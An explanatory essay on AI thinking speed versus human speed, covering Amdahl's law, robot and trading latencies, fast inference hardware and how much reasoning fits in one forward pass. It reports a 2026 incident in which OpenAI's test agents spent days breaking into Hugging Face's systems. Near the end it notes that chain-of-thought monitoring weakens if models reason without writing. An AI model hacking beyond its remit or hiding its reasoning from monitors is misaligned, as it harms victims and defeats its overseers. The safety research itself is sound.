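An engineer who works on chips for running AI models took this further in the comments. He argued that the brain has a physical synapse for every connection, so a fair comparison would give a model one multiplying circuit for each of its parameters. He estimated that an H100 contains about 564,000 such circuits. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size he assumed for GPT-3.5, would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The H100's usual rating of 10^15 operations a second implies half as many circuits per chip, which would double the silicon needed. He expected such a machine to run one to two million times faster than a brain.

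To check this, he assumed that a person takes 300 ms to respond to an event and that about 187 layers of neurons take part. If each layer of the machine needs ten ticks, including the time to pass results along, the whole response takes 1,870 ticks. He acknowledged that fitting those into a millionth of the human time would require a clock of about 6.25 billion ticks a second. The H100's clock runs at 1.755 billion, so the machine would respond in just over a microsecond, about 280,000 times faster than the person. His own figures therefore give a speedup well below a million, but still far above the 10,000 of Yudkowsky and Soares.

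Erdil found the proposal speculative because the layers still have to run in order and light could not cross a chip that large between clock ticks. The engineer answered that he would use about 10,000 chips instead of one, with a cluster for each layer and optical links between the clusters, so that each chip could keep its fast clock. Erdil replied that sending data over the links would delay each token in much the same way.

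Neither of them showed how long the links would take, which mostly determines the speed-up. They disagreed less about whether anyone would build such a machine. The engineer himself expected nobody to, because the same silicon and electricity bring in far more money when many users share slower hardware. He also saw no value in extra speed for the models of the time, which tended to go badly wrong within minutes when left to work alone.

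### Quality against speed

Another reader thought speed should be judged by how quickly a system solves a problem, not by how many operations it performs. This reader wrote that whenever AI could do a task at all, it did it far faster than people. Early computers could do only arithmetic, but they were already much faster at it. Models now produce text and pictures much faster than writers and artists do, whatever the quality of the results.

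Erdil replied that "far faster" lumps together gaps of very different sizes. A computer multiplies 32-bit integers at least ten billion times as fast as a person. The lead in writing is much smaller. A person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second, and Erdil put a model's 50 tokens a second at about 20 words, a 20-fold lead. (The usual conversion would give nearer 40.) He expected the lead to shrink further as tasks become harder, because AI systems trade quality against serial speed. A program can produce random tokens almost instantly, and removing layers from a model makes each pass quicker but the text worse. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but Erdil considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on difficult tasks.

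Erdil later found that the shortest possible time per token grows with about the square root of a model's size. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 ms per token, so the largest took only eight times as long as the smallest despite being nearly 70 times its size. If the pattern held, a model a thousand times larger than PaLM's biggest would take about a second per token on the same hardware, too long to produce even one token within a human reaction time.

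Erdil used chess in 1997 as an example of machines that could match people only by working more slowly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were rated 2,400 to 2,500, a few hundred points below Kasparov. Erdil argued that they could have played at the champion's level if they had orders of magnitude more time than a human player gets. People said computers had mastered chess when the machines could win under normal time limits, and didn't describe the earlier programs as superhuman but slow. In his view, this makes the claim that AI is always faster at what it can do true by definition.

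One reader doubted Erdil's chess history. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, extra time had traditionally helped people more than programs, because people concentrated on the few lines worth exploring. A 1990s home computer might also have run out of memory long before it reached Kasparov's level. Others pointed out that Erdil had meant to give the extra time only to the machine. Someone objected that by this standard computers were already superhuman at Go in 1950, because programmers knew how to search every possible game, even though each move would have taken an absurd number of years.

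The chess example shows that a machine can be as good as a person and slower, but that period in chess was short. Erdil granted this more generally. The extra computing power that machines need to match the best people tends to fall steeply, so they pass quickly from much slower to much faster. He attributed this to better software and greater throughput rather than great serial speed. He also said he thinks AIs can think faster than people. When another commenter predicted that AIs would sooner or later think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a human, Erdil called the claim too ill-defined to be true. He said he would probably agree that for any task some AI system will be that much faster if it can use as much computing power as it needs, but he rejected reaching that conclusion by dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate. The commenter answered that the prediction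 probably meant something else, such as a single AI doing all the varied work of founding a company at that speed, except where it has to wait for other people.

One commenter also suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and AI models can do, preferably the hardest of those. By that standard, the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil objected that, by the same reasoning, a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter accepted this for arithmetic, and added that if future systems improved their answers by searching through many possibilities, they could again become slower than people at the hardest problems while remaining faster at easy ones.

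## The case that sensing and acting set the pace

The chip engineer who sketched a machine a million times faster than a brain did not think a robot could use that speed. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he wrote that motors cannot move that fast and that a camera needs time to gather enough light for each picture. He expected the physical world to limit research at much smaller speed-ups.

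A machine that responds to an event has to take a sensor reading, pass it to a computer, work out what to do, send a command and carry out the action. Faster thinking shortens only the time spent working out what to do, so beyond some point further gains barely speed up the response.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic goes back to 1967, when Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued against relying on many processors working side by side. Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, noted that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share, but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, a computer would then work only five to seven times faster. Others later turned the argument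 into a formula, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. However large s gets, the overall speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p).

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and makes the whole trip 2.5 times faster. No car could make the trip more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop remains.

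The same sum works for a machine that sees something and moves. With round values chosen only for illustration, including a camera that takes 60 pictures a second:

17 ms for a camera frame + 40 ms of network delay + 200 ms of computing + 100 ms of movement = 357 ms

| Computing speed-up | Computing time | Total response | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 ms | 357 ms | – |
| 10 | 20 ms | 177 ms | 2.0 times |
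| 1,000 | 0.2 ms | 157.2 ms | 2.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 ms | 157.0 ms | 2.3 times |

The first tenfold speed-up in thinking saves 180 ms, but going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up saves only 0.2 ms. A similar limit applies to people. The eye, nerve and muscle take 100 to 130 ms of a 250 ms reaction, so a person who could notice and decide instantly would press a button only about twice as fast.

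Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Some computer scientists later objected that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A fast AI could likewise use its speed to think more before it responds. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person and spent the full 200 ms computing, it would do 33 minutes' worth of human thinking. Its response would be far better considered, though no earlier. Sensing and acting therefore limit how soon a machine can respond much more than they limit how much it can think first.

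### Measured delays in robots

Engineers have timed these steps on real robots. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, worked with a two-armed robot that folds clothes. Its model takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and produces a short sequence of movements. The picture took 17.7 ms to get its timestamp and another 32.8 ms to reach the computer. The model then ran for 61.6 ms, and the arm followed a command after 15.3 ms:

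17.7 + 32.8 + 61.6 + 15.3 = 127.4 ms

The model refines each plan in ten rounds of calculation. The team retrained it to use two, which cut its time to 22.0 ms but made the robot slightly worse at its task. The model became 2.8 times faster, but the sum of the stage times became only 1.45 times faster, at 87.8 ms. That sum leaves out the time data spent moving between computers and waiting in queues, so the real gain would be even smaller.

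*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a miniature car, built for about $235, in which the model accounts for even less of the delay. A camera on the car sends pictures over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network chooses the steering and speed. The median time from picture to motor was 59.5 ms. The network's calculation took 2.5 ms of that, and sending the picture took 27.4 ms. Each picture also waited its turn for about 13 ms, which better scheduling could shorten without a faster chip.

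A robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes about 40 ms to go from sensing to issuing a command, and the cameras again account for most of that time.

| Robot | Measured delay | Model's part | Gain if the model took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes-folding robot, original model | 127.4 ms | 61.6 ms | 1.9 times |
| Clothes-folding robot, shortened model | 87.8 ms | 22.0 ms | 1.3 times |
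| Robot in *Emergent Dexterity* | about 40 ms | about 5 ms | 1.1 times |
| Miniature car | 59.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.04 times |

The cameras took longer than the 17 ms in the illustration, because a computer cannot use a picture until the camera has exposed it, read it out and sent it. Network delays were usually much shorter than 40 ms but less predictable. In *SLIM* (2025), which describes a four-legged robot with an arm, a message took about 0.2 ms by cable and 5 ms by Wi-Fi, though Wi-Fi delays sometimes jumped to 100 ms.

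The measured times for action, 15.3 ms for the clothes-folding robot and 7.4 ms for the car, cover only the start of a movement. Reaching across a table takes far longer, and the 100 ms in the illustration includes some of that time. Human reaction time is also measured only up to the start of the response, and by that measure all these robots typically respond in about half the human time or less.

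They manage this with models that answer quickly, and performance soon suffers when computing is slower. In *Emergent Dexterity*, raising the model's delay to 60 ms made the robot's movements jerky and its performance much worse. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), the completion rate for simulated tasks fell from about 88% to 28% as the delay grew twentyfold. A large model that wrote out its reasoning before each movement could take seconds to respond, and speeding it up would at first shorten that time almost in proportion.

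Once computing is fast, the remaining problems are mostly physical. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a small module that takes 2 ms to correct each movement using the latest image. The module raised the arm's success rate on real tasks from 51% to 73%, a smaller gain than in simulation. They attributed the smaller gain to less predictable object motion, noisy observations and motor delays.

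### When every step is electronic

Financial trading doesn't involve waiting for motors to move. When news changes what a share is worth, fast traders race to buy or sell at the old price before others withdraw their offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015 and included failed orders, which show who lost each race.

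The length of a race measures the gap between rivals, not their reaction times. *Latency & Performance*, a guide to trading systems, gives a reaction time from the derivatives exchange Eurex, where the shortest interval between market data leaving the exchange and an order arriving in reply was 2,787 nanoseconds, or 2.8 microseconds. About 90,000 such intervals would fit into a human reaction time. Eurex's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* describes one way traders reach such speeds. The fastest may start sending a reply when the first bit of market data arrives, then read the rest and alter the reply while it is still going out.

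An exchange that takes 2.8 microseconds leaves very little time for thinking. Nvidia's A100 chip takes 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and a language model running at 50 tokens a second takes 20 ms to produce one token, about 7,000 times as long as the whole exchange. A large model would therefore be the slow part of an electronic loop, and by Amdahl's law, speeding it up would greatly shorten the response time. If the messages took 3 microseconds and the computing 20 ms, making the computing 1,000 times faster would make the response about 870 times faster.

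The same reasoning applies to programs that attack or defend computer networks, as long as the machines are close together. A signal in optical fibre takes about 30 ms to travel 6,000 kilometres, so a question sent across an ocean and its answer travel for about 60 ms in total, however fast the computers are.

### When a person has to notice

A person in the loop usually adds far more delay than a camera or a motor, and little of that delay comes from slow nerves. Couto and colleagues cite 0.7 to 1.5 seconds for a driver to perceive a hazard and brake, about three to six times a simple reaction time. Drivers first have to recognise that they need to brake.

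Supervising a computer system can take much longer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July.

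That finding came nine days after the attack began, a delay more than three million times as long as a human reaction time. If people could react instantly, it would have come only a fraction of a second sooner. The dates don't show how much of the delay was spent noticing a problem and how much was spent tracing its cause, and one incident is weak evidence of the usual delay. Still, the attack had been over for a week by then, so the agents did not need to think 10,000 times faster than people to finish before OpenAI knew whose they were.

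### Slow experiments

Waiting for experiments could slow a fast thinker even more than waiting for people. Common laboratory bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide in good conditions, which would seem like 139 days to a mind running at the 10,000-fold rate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect such minds to notice that they spend most of their time waiting, and to plan around the slow steps or find ways to shorten them.

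Old observations may already contain the answer to a question, so no new test is needed. A fast thinker could also look for a quicker test, or run many quick but unreliable ones side by side. It could combine several experiments into one whose results take much more thought to interpret, since it could do that thinking quickly. Or it could build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest more speculative options, such as bacteria that take instructions by radio.

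People already balance planning against testing in this way. Programmers constantly test unfinished software because it is easy to change. Space probes are expensive to launch, so engineers plan them carefully and give them instruments flexible enough for experiments devised later.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on new data during the 1919 eclipse. In their view, a careful thinker could have accepted the theory without waiting for the eclipse. But the evidence from Mercury existed only because astronomers had spent generations recording the planet's position. No comparable records exist for a new protein, so a fast thinker might have to make it and see what it does.

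Amdahl wrote in 1967 that bottlenecks are hard to remove, because people would already have dealt with the easy ones, but he granted that computer designers had overcome each obstacle up to then.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. By their account, the planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion, but the project took 13 years and $2.7 billion. Better methods and equipment let researchers do most of the mapping in the last two years. If "most" means at least half, the mapping went more than five times as fast in those years as before.

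This supports the claim that people can speed up a slow physical process several times over without thinking any faster. It is weaker evidence that extra thinking speed would remove most of the waiting. The project still took 13 years, and whether it finished ahead of schedule depends partly on how cautious the schedule was. The better equipment also took time to build and test. Reading DNA can be sped up this way because many machines can work on different pieces at once, but finding out whether a drug is still safe after five years of use takes five years, unless someone discovers an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

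## How fast a large model can produce one step after another

A language model's speed depends on how quickly it can write one token after another when it doesn't have to wait for a camera, motor or laboratory. In January 2024, Erdil estimated this speed at about 50 tokens a second. By the summer of 2026, the fastest services ran very large models 15 to 20 times faster than that, and one company reported nearly 90 times that speed with a smaller model.

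### Why each token takes time

As a model processes the prompt (the text a user sends), it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that later passes can reuse them instead of recomputing them.

In each of those later passes, which produce the reply token by token, the chips fetch the first layer's parameters from memory, multiply them by the numbers that represent the latest token, and pass the result to the second layer. Fetching takes far longer than multiplying. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, generation takes only one or two operations per byte fetched from memory. Nvidia's H100 could do about 300 in the time a byte takes to arrive, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time when it is generating a single text.

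The minimum time per token is therefore roughly:

time per token = bytes of active parameters ÷ memory bandwidth + number of layers × delay per layer

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. The delay per layer is mostly the time the chips spend exchanging partial results. Only active parameters count because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token goes through just a few of them.

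On a single chip, the first term alone limits a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter to a few tens of tokens a second, according to the survey, even with the fastest memory of the usual kind.

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, worked out at Nvidia's research division what bigger machines could do. One of their examples is the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, on 128 chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Each parameter takes up one byte, and each chip reads four trillion bytes a second. The model has 126 layers, and they allow for three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each:

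405 billion bytes ÷ (128 × 4 trillion bytes per second) = 0.79 ms

126 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 0.57 ms

That makes 1.36 ms per token, or about 740 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues get 776, probably because they count a terabyte as 2^40 bytes, which raises the assumed memory speed by 10%. With eight chips, they get 86 tokens a second. Sixteen times as many chips therefore give nine times the speed, and the share of time spent on exchanges grows from under 1% to over 40%.

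An exchange time of 1.5 microseconds is optimistic for existing GPUs. Erdil used 6.8 microseconds for Nvidia's communication software, and with that exchange time the same 128 chips would produce only about 300 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues concluded that future hardware could easily pass 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

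### What speed costs

Most services choose to run well below their top speed. Once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to many users' texts before fetching the next, so one read serves a whole group of requests, called a batch. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can work on about 300 texts at once before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. If the chip had only parameters to read, a batch smaller than that would save no time. In practice, it must also read separate notes for each text, so smaller batches do speed up each reply, but fewer customers then share the cost of the chip.

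*Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a fast version of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which it promised would be 2.5 times faster. The standard version wrote about 40 tokens a second, while the fast one started above 100 but later slowed to about 70.

A large machine produces far more tokens in total than any one customer receives. NVIDIA's benchmark page *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists a combined output of about 2.5 million tokens a second for 288 of its GB300 chips running DeepSeek R1. A rack of 72 such chips reached 848 tokens a second in a single session with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (November 2026). The same rack had reached 596 about a month earlier.

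Storing parameters less precisely shortens the time needed to read them, since a 4-bit number takes a quarter as long to fetch as a 16-bit one. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi did this with its trillion-parameter model MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports that rounding the entire model to 4 bits made it worse at complex reasoning and programming, so the engineers rounded only the experts, which tolerate rounding best, and trained the model further with the rounding in place. In Xiaomi's own tests, the resulting model performed about as well as the 8-bit version.

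Cerebras avoids most of the reading time by keeping the parameters on the processor. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. Cerebras (2026) reports that the chip has 44 billion bytes of memory, spread among 900,000 small cores, and a total bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes a second. At that rate, it can read its entire memory in about two microseconds.

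But 44 billion bytes is very little for a large model. A single current Nvidia GPU has 288 billion. Cerebras therefore spreads a model over many wafers, each holding a few layers, and every token passes through them in turn. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one wafer's system cost $450,000. In one of their examples, running DeepSeek V4 takes 24 of these systems, and a customer could instead have five racks of Nvidia GPUs, with room for far more users and longer texts.

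Memory and links do not explain all of the remaining delay. A model with two trillion parameters of one byte each would fill 46 wafers. Reading all the parameters would take about 0.1 ms, and passing the token along at 5 microseconds a step would take another 0.23 ms, which would allow about 3,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) counts among the multi-trillion-parameter models, reaches at most 750 tokens a second on this hardware. The rest of the time presumably goes on arithmetic and on delays within each layer, so the formula gives only a lower limit on the delay.

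### Several tokens from one pass

In drafting, or speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens for a large one. Erdil allowed for this technique in his ceilings. The large model can check all the guesses in one pass because the guessed text is already there, like a prompt. It accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own choice. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the finished text is statistically just as good as text the large model wrote alone.

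A small model normally has to write its guesses one at a time, which limits how much time drafting saves. Xiaomi used a method called DFlash, in which the small model fills in a block of blanks at once. Drafting works best where the text is predictable, as much computer code is. If the large model rejects the first guess every time, it still produces only one token per pass, and the time spent drafting is wasted.

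With drafting, a count of tokens overstates how many steps of thought the large model has taken in sequence, because one pass can produce several tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second and averages four per pass makes 250 passes a second. In a human reaction time, it writes 250 tokens but runs through its layers only about 62 times. Predictable words come in groups, but a token that the small model can't guess still needs its own pass.

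These techniques let Xiaomi exceed the speeds that Davies and colleagues had calculated for large models on chips with the type of memory that current GPUs use. Their highest figure for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was 661 tokens a second on 128 chips. Xiaomi reports more than 1,000 for a larger model on eight GPUs. Eight of the study's chips would take about 16 ms to read all of that model's trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which would allow only 64 passes a second. Xiaomi's machine reads only the experts it uses, and each pass yields several tokens. The study's figures for DeepSeek-V3 match a machine that reads every parameter for every token, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them per token, so the calculated limit was too low for a single user.

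Diffusion models start with a rough or blank block of text and improve many tokens at the same time over a small number of rounds, rather than writing them in order. MPost's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury 2, Diffusion-Based Reasoning Model* reports that Mercury 2 produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, about three times the speed of competing models at a similar price. Early users described its quality as competitive, but this is much weaker evidence than benchmark scores.

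Token counts are even less informative about the number of sequential steps in diffusion models, which generate the tokens in a block together over several rounds. If a model finishes a block of 100 tokens in ten rounds, it runs 100 rounds a second when producing 1,000 tokens a second. Tokens within a block can't each build on all the finished tokens before them, as they do in ordinary generation.

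The simplest way to increase speed is to use a smaller model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that the model generates more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware.

### Measured speeds

Special hardware overtook Erdil's estimate a month after he published it. Fortune (2024) reports that the chip company Groq showed a chatbot writing 500 tokens a second in February 2024. Groq reached 800 in April, and its competitor SambaNova claimed more than 1,000 in May. By the end of September, Cerebras claimed more than 2,000. These demonstrations mostly used open models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

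In August 2026, the same kind of hardware began to serve one of the leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Cerebras says the model keeps the same parameters and precision as on GPUs. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. These figures imply that the standard service runs at about 54 tokens a second, so Erdil's number, which he derived for a chip from 2020, still describes ordinary service for a leading model quite well.

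Whole tasks speed up less than writing does. Cerebras found that Ultrafast completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard service. If writing became 14 times faster and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that writing took up a little under 90% of the original time. The rest could include running programs and waiting for other services.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) also timed the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The model finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The comparison comes from the company that sells the hardware, and the two models ran in different software. If the faster model answered the questions one after another, it spent about 16 seconds on each, or 64 human reaction times, because it reasons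 at length before answering.

Xiaomi's fast service, from June 2026, peaked at about 1,200 tokens a second. It was about ten times as fast as the normal service and cost three times as much. It was available for only two weeks, to approved applicants.

The highest figure so far comes from a new Cerebras system, the CS-4. Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. Cerebras says this is up to 30 times faster than GPUs, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the company doesn't name the GPU systems used in the comparison.

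Cerebras (2026) promises more than 1,000 tokens a second for models with over ten trillion parameters. That figure is an extrapolation, but the links between wafers would be fast enough. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill about 230 wafers, and at 2 microseconds per link, each token would spend less than half a millisecond travelling between them. With the previous generation's 5-microsecond links, travel alone would have taken more than a millisecond, too long to reach 1,000 tokens a second. The company is aiming in 2027 for 5,000 tokens a second on the largest models and 10,000 on smaller open ones.

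| System | Tokens per second | Tokens in 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard service | 40 | 10 |
| Erdil's estimate from January 2024 | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 188 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, single session | 848 | 212 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro UltraSpeed | 1,000 | 250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Cerebras's 2027 target for smaller models | 10,000 | 2,500 |

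In one human reaction time, GPT-5.6 Sol can write 188 tokens, or 141 words at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens. A person speaking at 150 words a minute needs 56 seconds to say that many, so the model is roughly 225 times faster. The smaller model on the CS-4 could write five and a half minutes' worth of speech in the same time. Both are far short of the 42 minutes that a 10,000-fold speed-up would give, although words spoken are a crude measure of thought.

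### The wait for the first token

The table assumes that the model is already writing when the quarter-second begins. In practice, there is a delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply, called the time to first token. In late 2024, this delay for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was 240 ms on Cerebras, 430 ms on Google and 1,770 ms on Amazon. Cerebras then wrote 969 tokens a second, or 242 in a full quarter-second, but the 240 ms delay would leave only 10 ms, enough for about ten tokens. Google and Amazon would not have produced anything by the end of the quarter-second.

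The delay includes the time the request spends crossing the network, any time in a queue, and the time taken to process the prompt. Processing a short prompt adds little to the delay. Eight of the Blackwell-like chips in the study by Davies and colleagues would take about 13 ms to pass either one token or a hundred through the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and they would spend nearly all of that time reading parameters.

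Long prompts are different, because the arithmetic grows with every token. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from programming tools and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, and the eight chips can together do 18 million billion operations a second:

2 × 405 billion × 96,300 ÷ (1.8 × 10^16 per second) = 4.3 seconds

That is 17 human reaction times before the first word. The wait would be much shorter if the system had kept its notes on most of the text from an earlier request, or if the model used only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Separate chips that are better at processing prompts can also do this work and send their notes to the CS-4, but the transfer takes time. Xie and colleagues put it at several milliseconds for a long text on the previous system.

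So the delay arises mostly in shared services that receive long requests from far away. A dedicated machine close to the source of the signal, with nearly all its prompt already processed, could begin writing within a small fraction of the quarter-second. Its first tokens might still not be an answer, because many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. At 750 tokens a second, a chain of 2,000 tokens takes 2.7 seconds.

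### Heat and distance

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip turns into heat. A Cerebras wafer of the previous generation draws 25 kilowatts over 462 square centimetres, which Xie and colleagues put at roughly 50 watts per square centimetre. That is about six times as much as a kitchen hotplate produces over the same area. Air can't carry the heat away fast enough, so cooled water runs through a copper plate pressed against the silicon. The wafer and the circuit board beneath it also expand by different amounts as they warm, and the difference is enough to crack an ordinary chip package.

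Doubling the speed took about twice the power. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) attribute the gain to a faster clock and a larger power supply, with the same generation of wafer. Power use rises in proportion to the clock rate and to the square of the voltage. Cerebras kept the voltage almost unchanged by placing the power converters half a millimetre from the wafer. Another tenfold gain from clock rate alone would require more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre at the same voltage, and probably more because faster clocks usually need higher voltages.

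Smaller transistors won't let a wafer hold much more memory. Cerebras's first wafer held 18 billion bytes, its second 40 billion and its third only 44 billion, because the type of memory it uses has almost stopped shrinking. Adding memory requires either more wafers, each of which adds a delay, or stacking memory on top of the processor, which makes heat harder to remove. Cerebras plans to stack memory in a later system.

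Distance hardly matters yet. Light travels 600 metres in the 2 microseconds that a signal takes between two wafers, which sit in the same rack or a nearby one. It would matter for a vastly larger machine. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil imagined a single chip with 10^15 multiplying circuits, about one for every synapse in the brain by the highest common estimate. It would need about two billion times the silicon of an H100, or some two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre:

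300,000 kilometres per second ÷ 1 kilometre = 300,000 ticks per second, or 300 kHz

If the entire chip had to run on one clock, that clock could tick no faster than that limit. This is nearly 6,000 times slower than an H100's clock, but it still allows 75,000 ticks in a human reaction time, compared with about 50 neural steps in the brain.

The effect on a language model depends on how its layers are arranged on the chip. If each of 100 layers stretched across the whole chip, every token would have to cross it 100 times, which would limit the chip to about 3,000 tokens a second. If the layers lay side by side, each token would cross the chip only once, and the limit from distance would be closer to 300,000 tokens a second.

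Erdil also suggested that such a slow clock might produce so little heat that engineers could stack the circuits in three dimensions, further shortening the distances between them. At an H100's clock rate, the circuits would use about 1.2 trillion watts, roughly a third of the electricity the world generates. At 300 kHz, they might need only about 200 million watts if power fell in proportion to the clock rate, though real chips also leak current when idle. Packing the circuits closer together would allow a faster clock, but that would produce more heat.

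## How much reasoning fits into a single pass

A model can sometimes answer in one token a question that takes a person several minutes. Tokens per second understates the model's speed in those cases, because it counts every token as the same amount of thought. How often this happens depends on how much work the model's layers can do between the end of the question and the first word of the answer.

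### A fixed number of steps per token

If a model is asked who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is and must reply with only a name, it has to identify the singer and then his mother without writing down the singer's name. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier experiments on such questions. The first fact tended to appear in early layers and the second in later ones. When researchers copied a result from a late layer back into an earlier one, models corrected up to 66% of their wrong answers. A plausible explanation is that the first fact had appeared only after the layers that could look up the second had run.

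In an ordinary model, a result from a late layer can reach the early layers only as a written token, which the next pass takes as input. A chain of thought therefore gives the model another pass through its layers for every token it writes, while a model that has to answer immediately gets only one pass, however hard the question is.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, worked out how long that run is for Google's open Gemma 3 models. They counted the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can happen side by side count only once. For the version with 27 billion parameters, the limit is:

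steps = 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the text)

This comes to 11,662 steps for the longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens allows only 140 fewer. A longer prompt greatly increases the parallel computation in the layers but hardly lengthens the chain. These figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer steps.

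The brain's steps can be counted in roughly the same way. A neuron that weighs 1,000 inputs, adds them up and then fires or stays silent takes about 12 simple operations in a row: one multiplication, ten rounds of adding in pairs and one comparison. At 5 ms per neural step, about 600 such operations fit into a human reaction, and about 430,000 into three minutes of thought. One pass through Gemma has up to 20 times as many operations in a row as the reaction, but less than a thirtieth as many as the three minutes. A model that solves a three-minute problem in one pass must therefore do many of the person's steps at the same time or skip them, for example by drawing on stored answers.

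Computer scientists widely believe that certain tasks, including some forms of planning, need long chains of steps no matter how much work runs in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a model of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

### Three minutes without a chain of thought

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026), known as *Think Fast*, reports how much models can do under this restriction. The researchers were concerned about safety, because companies read a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions, and this works less well if the model can reason at length without writing anything.

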